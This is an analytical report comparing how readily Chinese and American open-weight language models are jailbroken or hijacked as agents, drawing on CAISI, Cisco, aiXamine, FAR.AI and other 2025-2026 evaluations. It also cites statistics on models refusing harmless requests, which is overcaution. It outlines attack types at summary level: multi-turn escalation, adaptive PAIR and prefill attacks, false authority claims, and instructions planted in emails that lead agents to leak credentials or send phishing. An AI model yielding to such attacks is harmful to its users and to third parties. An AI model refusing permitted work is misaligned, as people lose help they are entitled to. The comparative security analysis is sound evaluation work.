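Even the two gpt-oss models can give different results. In one of OpenAI's tests, a developer instructed the model not to output a certain phrase, and a user tried to trick it into saying it. The larger model passed 91% of the time and the smaller one 66%. A tester who picked the smaller model because it was cheaper to run would set a lower American baseline on this test.

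Chinese models can be compared with several American ones, so a claim that they are less safe than "American open models" is incomplete unless the American model, its size and the attack are specified. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek allowed a comparison with a specific American open-weight model because it included gpt-oss, which had been released only weeks earlier.

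## The US government's DeepSeek evaluation, September 2025

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: the original R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It was the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models by a government agency, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of these, only gpt-oss has downloadable weights, so it provides the evaluation's only comparison between American and Chinese open-weight models.

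NIST's announcement of the evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports two main security results. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as those built on American frontier models. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model in both tests, so the other two DeepSeek models tested presumably did no better. V3.1 was the newest and most capable of the three, which suggests that DeepSeek's models had become more capable without becoming harder to attack.

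### How CAISI ran the models

Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the developers' services. This can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because CAISI must have reached the closed models through systems their developers control. "Locally" also may not mean on CAISI's own machines, since CAISI ran DeepSeek V4's weights on cloud GPUs for its 2026 evaluation of that model.

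Where the model is hosted matters because the weights don't include DeepSeek's filter. In the company's own tests, the filter cut R1's rate of unsafe answers under jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3%.

### Jailbreak results

NIST refers to one common jailbreaking technique, and Ticong to public jailbreak prompts. Neither explains how CAISI chose the jailbreaks it used. A public jailbreak tests basic resistance, because developers have had the chance to train against it. A model that fails 94% of the time has very little protection against unskilled attackers. An 8% failure rate is weaker evidence of strength, because an attack designed for that model might succeed much more often, as CAISI had seen in its earlier hijacking tests.

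The requests in the evaluation ranged from hijacking webcams to running romance-investment frauds, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a 2026 Just Security article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department.

| Account | Requests | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Overtly malicious requests | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Ticong | Phishing, malware and other restricted uses | 95–100% | 5–12% |
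| Just Security | Hacking and online scams | 100% (one model, not named) | Refused nearly all |

The 94% average for R1-0528 falls outside Ticong's range of 95–100%, which probably covers different models or only some of the requests. The discrepancy is small compared with the gap between DeepSeek and the American models. The Just Security article also leaves out the jailbreak, so readers could think the DeepSeek model complied with plain requests.

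NIST's announcement does not explain how CAISI graded the answers or how many requests it used. It says only that the models "responded to" the requests, although Ticong describes DeepSeek's answers as detailed. Grading errors probably explain little of the 86-percentage-point gap, since uneven grading created a false gap of 14 points in Chouldechova and colleagues' example. Grading matters more for judging how much the answers would have helped a criminal.

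### What the average implies about gpt-oss

NIST's announcement combines the American models' results and gives no separate jailbreak figure for gpt-oss, but the 8% average sets an upper limit. If CAISI gave all four American models equal weight, gpt-oss responded to at most about 32% of the requests (4 × 8%), and to that many only if the three closed models refused everything. If CAISI averaged fewer models, the limit would be lower. If Ticong's range of 5–12% describes individual models, gpt-oss responded to at most 12%.

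All this assumes that gpt-oss was one of the reference models in the jailbreak test. If it was, its result differed from R1-0528's by at least 60 percentage points. If CAISI also ran both models' weights itself, filters can't explain that difference. The result would also be consistent with OpenAI's tests, in which the larger gpt-oss model gave unsafe answers to about 2% of known jailbreaks. NIST does not state which of the two gpt-oss sizes CAISI used.

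A large gap between R1-0528 and gpt-oss would not show that Chinese open-weight models in general have weaker guardrails than American ones. CAISI tested no Llama model, though Llama 3.1 had failed 96% of the time in Cisco's test, and its Chinese models all came from DeepSeek. In DeepSeek's own tests, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had resisted jailbreaks much better than R1's weights. A comparison of Qwen with Llama might have produced a much smaller gap, or even a reversed one.

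### Agent hijacking

CAISI had earlier used AgentDojo for such tests, a framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and a bank. The agent usually receives an ordinary task and simulated tools, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction.

In the DeepSeek evaluation, which also used a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login credentials. R1-0528 followed planted instructions 12 times as often as the American models did on average, but this ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which could have been 12% and 1%, or 96% and 8%. The American average cannot have been much above 8%, since 12 times that is close to 100%.

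News reports give two of the underlying rates, both for other DeepSeek models. According to Ticong, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model produced none.

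Even the American rate of 4% can be dangerous for an agent that reads email all day. If an attacker sends ten messages and each has an independent 4% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34%. At 37% per message, it is about 99%. Real attempts are not fully independent, but a persistent attacker could still succeed at the American rate.

American products have also had serious flaws. OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf. CAISI found that an attacker could combine them with a hijacking attack to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. In the later public contest, CAISI found that more capable models were not uniformly more resistant to hijacking, so DeepSeek's lower capability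 scores are not enough to explain its hijacking results.

NIST compares DeepSeek's hijacking rate with that of "frontier" American models, a term that may exclude gpt-oss. OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy tests of gpt-oss did not cover planted instructions. The hijacking result is therefore weaker evidence for comparing the two countries' open-weight models than the jailbreak result.

### Who gets hurt

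A user who jailbreaks R1-0528 to get a phishing email gets what they wanted, and the victim is whoever receives the email. Refusal training protects other people from the user, but a user who is refused can switch to another model or alter the weights.

Hijacking makes a model act against its own user. For example, a company might ask an agent to summarise its inbox, and the agent might send the company's passwords to a stranger. The company did not want this and often will not notice it until later. Unlike a criminal running a jailbroken model, it has good reason to add defences.

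Running the weights privately keeps the user's data off DeepSeek's servers in China, but it gives little protection against hijacking, because an email with planted instructions can reach an agent wherever it runs. For a business choosing a model, the hijacking result probably matters more than the jailbreak result. Jailbreaks matter mainly if the business offers the model to the public, because customers may then use the service to do harm.

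### The dispute over filters

CAISI tested DeepSeek's weights without DeepSeek's filter, but it accessed the closed models through their developers' systems, presumably with whatever filters those developers applied. This is a fair way to measure what people get when they download DeepSeek. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* says open models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks because people who run them locally lack a risk control system. According to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and none of those copies included the filter.

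Many people use DeepSeek through other companies' services instead. V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, according to Ticong. These hosts can add filters, but customers can't assume they do. Microsoft, for example, states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, which include open-weight Chinese models. It leaves risk and safety evaluation to the customer, according to Just Security. CAISI's results are a reasonable guide to such a service if the host adds no filters.

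These figures are a poor measure of how well each country's developers train their models to refuse. If the closed models' filters blocked 80% of the harmful answers that would otherwise reach users, an 8% rate with the filter would imply a rate of 0.08 / (1 − 0.80) = 40% without it. The gap between DeepSeek and the closed models would shrink from 86 points to 54. If the filters blocked 90%, the closed models' underlying rate would be 80%, and the gap would shrink to 14 points. These block rates are hypothetical, but the true ones could make nearly as much difference.

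*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) later measured how often filters on commercial services reject harmful requests before the model generates anything. Researchers sent each request to each model ten times without a jailbreak. The filters rejected most of the biological requests, though a request blocked on one try could get through on the next. Rejection rates were lower in other subjects, which limits what the result implies about CAISI's test, where the requests described so far concerned hacking and fraud.

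Testing DeepSeek through its official service might have narrowed the gap, as the 4.3% figure for R1 suggests. But DeepSeek measured that figure itself, using attacks that did not adapt to the filter. Later evidence suggests that access through a service may not help much. The safety research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skill attackers jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98–100% of the time in every subject tested. One published jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged for anyone with API access.

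The filters matter less for the comparison with gpt-oss, and they may also matter less for hijacking. DeepSeek's keyword search covers only the user's message, which is harmless in a hijacking attack. The malicious text is in a file or web page, so the filters would probably miss many of these attacks.

### Political framing and criticism

The evaluation had a political mandate, since President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His claim about foreign AI goes well beyond the evidence, because CAISI tested models from only one foreign company, China's DeepSeek.

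Supporters of restrictions quickly took up the results. Representative Darin LaHood hoped they would win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, according to Axios. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies compared the spread of Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids". The hijacking result is more relevant to such a ban than the jailbreak result, because an official's agent might handle sensitive files, while officials are unlikely to ask for malware.

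Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a political "hit piece". Hartford makes Dolphin, the model whose refusals were trained away, and so has a stake in how governments treat open-weight models. Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-trained American ones, and attributes this to DeepSeek spending less on safety training, but objects to what CAISI compared and what people concluded from it.

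CAISI included another open model, gpt-oss, so the objection that it included none is wrong. Hartford even mentions gpt-oss in the same essay, calling it "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but giving no test results. The narrower complaint that CAISI left out Llama and Mistral is sound, because either would have helped show whether DeepSeek was unusually weak or gpt-oss was unusually strong.

Hartford also objects that outsiders cannot reproduce results from CAISI's private benchmarks. This is true, but keeping test questions private also prevents developers from training on them. CAISI used public benchmarks too, and anyone with enough computing power can try public jailbreaks on DeepSeek's weights. Another complaint is that CAISI did not test older American models such as GPT-3. Testing them might have shown that DeepSeek was at a stage American companies had already passed, but would have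 been little help to someone choosing a model in September 2025.

Hartford's essay is most persuasive on the difference between DeepSeek's app and its weights. Using the app or DeepSeek's API sends data to servers in China, while running the weights on one's own machine does not. Hartford accuses NIST of blurring the two by counting downloads while warning about national security. He also stresses that the evaluation found no backdoors or spyware, but NIST did not claim in its announcement to have found any. NIST's security findings concern jailbreaks and hijacking, both of which affect downloaded weights. Hartford advises businesses to test any model for vulnerabilities and add a guard model such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard, which is close to what DeepSeek recommends.

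### The unpublished test of R1

The September evaluation was apparently not the government's first test of R1. The former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results were held up internally for months because the Commerce Department's leadership was indecisive. This is one person's first-hand account, and it includes no test results. The author also argues for restrictions on Chinese models and more money for CAISI, and the story supports the case for faster testing.

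If the account is accurate, the government had its own evidence during the months when the public had to rely largely on companies that sold guardrails. Publishing it earlier could have shown whether Cisco's 100% success rate held up under a different attack. The delay is also some evidence against the idea that officials were eager to discredit DeepSeek, although it also fits a decision to publish only when the results suited them.

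### Kimi K2 Thinking

In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model Moonshot had released on November 6. The evaluation, published on December 12, covers the model's abilities, political censorship and adoption. It contains no jailbreak or hijacking results, so it provides no evidence of how Moonshot's safeguards compared with DeepSeek's.

CAISI found that Kimi's answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but only 7% in English. These censorship results don't measure safety, because a model can follow the party line closely and still write malware on request. R1 had already shown a similar split in China Unicom's tests, where it refused political questions far more often than questions about discrimination.

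The evaluation shows how much each model might help a hacker if it failed to refuse. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on two tests of hacking skill.

| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | Open | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 36.7 | 40.0 |
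| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 26.7 | 16.7 |

The American gpt-oss outscored all three DeepSeek models on both tests. A person using a public jailbreak would probably have got further with R1-0528, because it refused so rarely. Someone able to remove a model's refusals might have preferred the higher-scoring gpt-oss. OpenAI had shown before releasing gpt-oss that its refusals could be removed. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on one test and lost on the other, but how readily it would have helped such users was unknown. CAISI returned to refusals in 2026, when it set out to test the safeguards of Z.AI's GLM-5.2, among other things.

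## Open-weight models tested against each other, November 2025 to August 2026

CAISI's evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with only one American open-weight model, gpt-oss. Two later studies covered more developers. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) reported Cisco's tests of eight open-weight models from eight companies. In the aiXamine study (August 2026), Deniz and colleagues gave a partly different group of models the same jailbreaks and harmless requests.

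The table shows how often each model failed, in percent, so lower is better in every column. Deniz and colleagues publish scores out of 100, so the 99.5 they gave Qwen3.5-27B for jailbreak resistance appears here as 0.5. The two teams used different requests, attacks and graders, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Country | Year | Chang and colleagues: single prompts | Chang and colleagues: conversations | Deniz and colleagues: jailbreaks | Deniz and colleagues: harmless requests refused |
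|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | France | 2024 | 22.0 | 92.8 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | 2024 | 16.7 | 87.0 | 52.2 | 6.0 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | US | 2024 | 6.4 | 54.2 | 43.2 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 2025 | – | – | 48.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | US | 2025 | 15.3 | 25.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B | China | 2025 | 12.7 | 86.2 | – | – |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.AI) | China | 2025 | 7.4 | 48.4 | – | – |
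| gpt-oss-20b | US | 2025 | 6.4 | 39.7 | 12.3 | 25.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 2025 | – | – | 8.1 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 2025 | 18.1 | 79.7 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | China | 2026 | – | – | 0.5 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 2026 | – | – | 0.8 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | US | 2026 | – | – | 26.4 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | US | 2026 | – | – | 27.3 | 17.7 |

Three American models appear in both studies. They rank in the same order in Cisco's conversations and aiXamine's jailbreak tests, with gpt-oss-20b the strongest, followed by Phi-4 and then Llama 3.3.

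### Single prompts and conversations

Cisco sent each model 1,024 single prompts picked at random from its own collection. It then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo pursue 96 harmful goals in conversations with the models, using five strategies, including role play, gradual escalation and splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. GPT-3.5 adapted its messages to each model's earlier answers, and the conversations averaged five to ten turns.

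The average attack success rate rose from 13% for single prompts to 64% in conversations, but the increase varied widely between models. Qwen3-32B resisted single prompts slightly better than Gemma 3 1B but failed more than three times as often in conversations. Phi-4 tied with gpt-oss-20b on single prompts and did about 15 points worse in conversations. The attack strategy mattered less than the model, as the success rates of the five strategies differed by at most about 15 points for any one model.

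The results for gpt-oss-20b roughly agree with OpenAI's own tests, in which it also did much worse in realistic conversations than against known jailbreaks.

Cisco's method has weaknesses. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by 2025, judged its own attacks, and Chang and colleagues give no error rates for its verdicts on each model. They report 499 conversations "across all models". If that is the total, each model had about 62, and the margin of error could reach 12 points either way. The difference between Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 would then be too small to be meaningful, but the 40-point difference between DeepSeek V3.1 and gpt-oss-20b would not.

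Gemma 3 1B's low attack success rate in conversation is the hardest result to trust. With only a billion parameters, the model may sometimes have been unable to produce what the attacker wanted, rather than refusing to. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) found it the most vulnerable of six small models. It timed out on 20 of the 73 jailbreak prompts and gave harmful answers to 49 of the 53 it completed. That study is also weak evidence, because timeouts were common and one Qwen model completed no answers, but it is a reason not to treat Gemma 3 1B as the safest model in Cisco's group.

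Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to what each company was trying to build. They note that Meta puts developers "in the driver seat" on safety, that Mistral says its model has no moderation mechanisms, and that Alibaba and DeepSeek do not discuss safety in their technical reports. Google and OpenAI describe more safety work, and their models had smaller gaps between results on single prompts and on conversations.

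This account is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from developers' documents and did not test it. It fits Llama poorly, because Meta had described extensive refusal training for Llama 3, yet Llama 3.3 did no better in conversation than Qwen3. Cisco ran the tests with its own security product, and one stated aim of the paper is to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions".

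### Written, coded and adaptive jailbreaks

Deniz and colleagues used three types of jailbreak. The first uses ready-made prompts with manipulative instructions or role play, and the second hides the request in a code or cipher. In the third, called PAIR, an attacking model rewrites its prompt to suit the target. The overall jailbreak score is the average of the three.

Success rates varied most between models under PAIR. It worked 4% of the time on Claude 4.5, 25% on GPT-5, 77% on xAI's closed Grok 4 and 80% on Google's closed Gemini 3. The ready-made prompts worked only 3% of the time on Grok 4 and 5% on Gemini 3. On DeepSeek-R1, the ready-made prompts worked 17% of the time, the coded requests 39% and PAIR 89%.

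The average also limits how often any one attack can have succeeded. Qwen3.5-27B failed 0.5% of the time overall, so PAIR succeeded against it less than 2% of the time, even if PAIR caused all the failures. By the same reasoning, PAIR succeeded against gpt-oss-120b at most about 24% of the time.

Closed models' overall failure rates ranged from 1.5% for Claude 4.5 to 52.6% for Grok 3. All five Qwen3.5 models in the main results matched or beat Claude, or came within a fraction of a percentage point of it. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, failed 1.4% of the time.

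The best like-for-like comparison is between Qwen3.5-27B, a Chinese model, and Gemma 4 31B, an American one. Both are from 2026 and similar in size, and the researchers ran both on their own machines. Qwen failed 0.5% of the time and Gemma 26.4%. Among older models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 came out within two months of each other and did about equally badly. Filters may have improved R1's result somewhat, because the researchers used it through a hosted service.

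Qwen3.5 resisted jailbreaks and gpt-oss had strong refusals, but both also refused many harmless requests, gpt-oss more often. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects, gpt-oss-120b refused 85%, Qwen3.5-27B 57%, Gemma 4 31B 39% and Llama 3.3 only 5%. Resisting jailbreaks does not require this much over-refusal, since Claude 4.5 resisted jailbreaks almost as well as Qwen3.5-27B but refused only 19% of the same harmless requests.

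Qwen3.5's near-perfect score against these jailbreaks also calls for caution, because the Qwen3.5 models had the lowest averages on the study's ordinary safety tests of the 20 models in the main results, at 85 to 87 out of 100. They scored at least 98 on seven of the nine tests but between 29 and 48 on the other two.

The study cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, which could also make a model look safer if it reasons at length and runs out of space before writing anything harmful. That can't be the whole explanation, because R1 also reasons at length and did badly. One of the tested models, gpt-oss-120b, graded many of the answers. Regrading everything with Gemma 3 27B barely changed the scores (r = 0.985), although a high correlation across all models can hide an error that affects only one of them. All the tests were in English.

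### MiniMax's perfect score

A third test, from November 2025, produced the most favourable headline for a Chinese developer. Holistic AI, a San Francisco company that sells AI governance tools, tested MiniMax M2, an open-weight reasoning model, alongside other Chinese models and two closed American ones. *What We Learned from Red Teaming the Latest Open Source Generative AI* reports that MiniMax and Claude resisted every jailbreak, while GPT-4.5 resisted 97%. All three gave safe responses more than 99% of the time.

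The other Chinese models varied widely. DeepSeek V3.2 resisted 87% of the jailbreaks and Qwen3-VL-32B resisted 84%, but Moonshot's Kimi K2 resisted only 42% and Alibaba's older QwQ-32B only 32%.

Holistic AI used about 300 prompts per model, some of them harmless, and does not report how many were jailbreaks. If there were 100, GPT-4.5 failed three and MiniMax none. Even if the two models were equally resistant to jailbreaks, all three failures would fall on GPT-4.5 about 12% of the time. The test therefore supports the claim that MiniMax was comparable to GPT-4.5, but not that it was better. It included no American open-weight model, so it does not directly compare the two countries' open-weight models.

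The company's commercial interest is more complicated than Cisco's. Its post ends by offering a platform to make Chinese open models ready for business use, so it benefits if customers believe these models are good enough to adopt but still need protection. *The Chinese AI Surge* (Kerravala, 2025), a TechRepublic article that called for impartial testing, repeated that recommendation.

MiniMax also did well in a pilot by the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, which graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with MiniMax close behind. The pilot used direct requests without jailbreaks, so it can't confirm the perfect score, but it provides some independent evidence that MiniMax had trained its models to refuse.

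### The spread among closed American models

Cisco followed its open-weight study with a study of 15 closed models, all American. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) report multi-turn attack success rates from 7.9% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.3% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. That 80-point range is wider than the 67-point range among the eight open-weight models.

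Nova 2 Lite's results also reversed the pattern of the earlier study, with failures on 34% of single prompts but in only 8% of multi-turn attacks. Multi-turn attacks are therefore not always harder for a model to resist than single prompts.

FAR.AI found a similar divide in July 2026. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, it built 1,500 jailbreaks by combining known techniques. Experts put together 500 of them, and the other 1,000 were random combinations. FAR.AI tested the jailbreaks on four closed American models, using requests about cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

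Grok 4.5 was vulnerable to 63 universal jailbreaks from the random set and 385 from the expert set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was vulnerable to 18 and 231. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost $58 for Grok, $278 for Gemini, and more than $14,000 for either of the other two.

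FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attempts, which is consistent with up to about 0.3% of such combinations working. It also left out attacks that adapt to the target, so Claude and GPT may be easier to break than these results suggest. The evidence that Grok and Gemini are weak is much stronger.

Closed models may still be harder to break on average. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. But that average is a poor guide to any particular closed model, because FAR.AI's cost estimates for four of them differ more than a hundredfold.

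### Why the rankings change

Much of the variation in results comes from whether an attack can adapt. A fixed set of jailbreaks becomes easier to resist as it ages, while an attacker that responds to the model's answers can keep trying new ones. This is probably why Gemini 3 and Grok 4 looked strong against ready-made prompts but weak against PAIR, an adaptive attack.

Older models show the same effect. In *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on US crimes, prompt-based jailbreaks had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B, while an early DeepSeek model was among the most vulnerable. The researchers did not run iterative attacks on open models because of limited resources. In January 2025, a Cisco attack that searched for better wordings had nearly always succeeded against the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

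Models differ very little in their resistance to some attacks. Anyone who runs a model's weights can use a prefill attack, which controls how the model's answer begins. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that these attacks worked on every model tested, often more than 95% of the time.

Settings that users may never notice, such as reasoning, can matter just as much. Turning on reasoning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn failure rate from 88% to 43% in Cisco's test. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, which tried one unpublished jailbreak on 23 models, reports a larger drop for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, from 99% to 24%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro used reasoning to give more detailed harmful answers.

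Every model in that experiment faced the same attack, so the results also show the effect of a model's age. The attack worked every time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on the newer Claude models. It worked nearly every time on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and on all the DeepSeek models, while the newer GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were more resistant. A difference in age can therefore be mistaken for a difference between countries.

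Other evidence points to improvement. Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter said in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving. But in FAR.AI's random search, the newer Grok 4.5 was vulnerable to more universal jailbreaks than Grok 4.3.

### Developer and country

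A model's country of origin predicts these scores poorly. In Cisco's conversations, the three Chinese open-weight models failed 71% of the time on average and the four American ones 52%. A gap this large could easily be due to chance, because in seven of the 35 ways to split the seven scores into groups of three and four, the group of three does at least as badly as the Chinese models did. Without Gemma 3 1B, the American average rises to 60%.

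In the aiXamine results, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the worst model in the table is American. Failure rates range from 0.5% to 48% for Chinese models and from 8% to 52% for American ones.

Knowing the developer is much more useful for predicting a model's failure rate, especially among models of the same generation. The five Qwen3.5 models failed between 0.5% and 1.4% of the time, although the largest has 30 times as many parameters as the smallest. The failure rates of the two gpt-oss models differed by about four percentage points, and those of the two Gemma 4 models by one. In Cisco's study of closed models, all five Claude models had multi-turn rates between 11% and 16%.

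Developers also rank fairly consistently across tests. Anthropic's recent models beat those of Google and xAI in the aiXamine, Cisco and FAR.AI tests, although the attacks differed. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, Concordia AI's monitoring of 15 developers in 2025 found that only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on its safeguard tests, while Google's models, also American, did not.

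Davies found that model capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance, and attributed the gains in resistance to engineering investment.

A developer's record can change quickly, though. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was among the weakest models in Cisco's conversations, but its successors had the best jailbreak scores in aiXamine. The attacks were different, so the two results don't show how much Alibaba improved. However, Holistic AI gave the same test to two Alibaba models of the same size. QwQ-32B resisted 32% of the jailbreaks, while the newer Qwen3-VL-32B resisted 84%.

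## The 2026 flagships: DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

By mid-2026, the leading Chinese open-weight models refused nearly all harmful requests made directly. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 also resisted public jailbreaks and agent hijacking far better than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. The gap with closed American services stayed wide in biology and in hacking by AI agents, where Chinese models kept helping with work that those services often blocked.

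Refusals also mattered more by then because the models had become better at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

Testers compared the new Chinese models mainly with closed American services, not with gpt-oss or another American open-weight model, so their results can't separate the effect of country from the effect of openness.

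### DeepSeek V4 Pro under attack

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models, but published only capability and cost results. FAR.AI tested the model's safeguards in May. For *Security Stress Test*, its researchers sent V4 Pro requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model blocked every direct request. The researchers then tried three kinds of attack.

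| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for the previous model | 100% | 15 minutes | The user's message |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | The message and the system prompt |
| Prefilled start of the answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes | The message, the system prompt and the start of the answer |

The most effective attack took the least work. Someone had posted it on social media for use against DeepSeek-V3.2, and FAR.AI reused it unchanged.

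V4 Pro's record on direct requests looks like progress from R1, whose weights gave unsafe answers to a quarter of plain questions in DeepSeek's own tests, although those questions were different. But either test alone would be misleading, because V4 Pro scored perfectly on plain requests and appeared to have no guardrails when tested with the public jailbreak.

The jailbroken answers also seem to have been useful. V4 Pro kept nearly all its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken, although Souly and colleagues had found that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse.

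### What the test implies about DeepSeek's filter

FAR.AI ran its tests through DeepSeek's official API, not on a private copy of the weights. DeepSeek had reported that the filter on its official service cut R1's unsafe answers under jailbreaks to 4.3%, so a jailbreak success rate near 100% on V4 Pro is surprising. DeepSeek may not run that filter on its API, or it may run one that missed these attacks or that flags answers only after the customer has received them. FAR.AI does not say which explanation is correct.

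The refusals of direct requests therefore probably came from the model, not a filter. The public jailbreak is a fixed text that works with many different requests, so each message presumably still contained the request's harmful words. A keyword filter that caught the direct requests should have caught many of the jailbroken ones too.

The recycled jailbreak is a well-known fixed text, and DeepSeek could have blocked it on its own API, at least until attackers reworded it. Open weights therefore don't explain why the attack still worked on DeepSeek's service. FAR.AI nevertheless treats it as an example of a risk that comes with open weights, which nobody can patch after release.

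### GLM-5.2 and public jailbreaks

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. This time CAISI also tested safeguards in some detail.

| CAISI's test | Set-up | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, plain and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, with or without the jailbreak |
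| Exploit development | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Plain and with public jailbreaks | Answered more than American models, fewer than other Chinese ones |
| Public hijacking attacks | Best of 31 attacks, in 12 combinations of goal and route | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking attacks tailored to the model | One goal and one route, five runs | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |

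CAISI plotted the refusal rates and described GLM-5.2's compliance with the hacking requests only as a "low percentage". There were only 30 requests, so even a model that refused all of them could have a true failure rate of several percent.

For each model, CAISI used whichever of the 30 jailbreaks worked best against it. This is a harder test than using the same jailbreak on every model, but an attacker could do better by switching jailbreaks whenever one failed. In September 2025, CAISI got R1-0528 to respond to 94% of malicious requests with one common jailbreak. The requests have changed since then, but the difference between 94% and a low percentage is large enough to show that Z.AI's model was much harder to jailbreak this way than R1-0528.

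CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained by counting keywords from a list written for each question. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's answers, so the model's few failures probably overstate what an attacker would have gained. V4 Pro kept its abilities when FAR.AI jailbroke it, but the two teams used different attacks, so this may not be a difference between the models.

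CAISI did not report any jailbreaks designed for GLM-5.2, so its result is weak evidence of how well the model would resist a skilled attacker.

### Hijacking

CAISI tested hijacking in a simulated office, where it hid instructions in the made-up emails, calendar entries and documents an agent worked with. The 12 combinations in the table pair four attacker goals with three places to hide the instructions. For each combination, CAISI chose the public attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another. GLM-5.2 never carried out the attacker's task.

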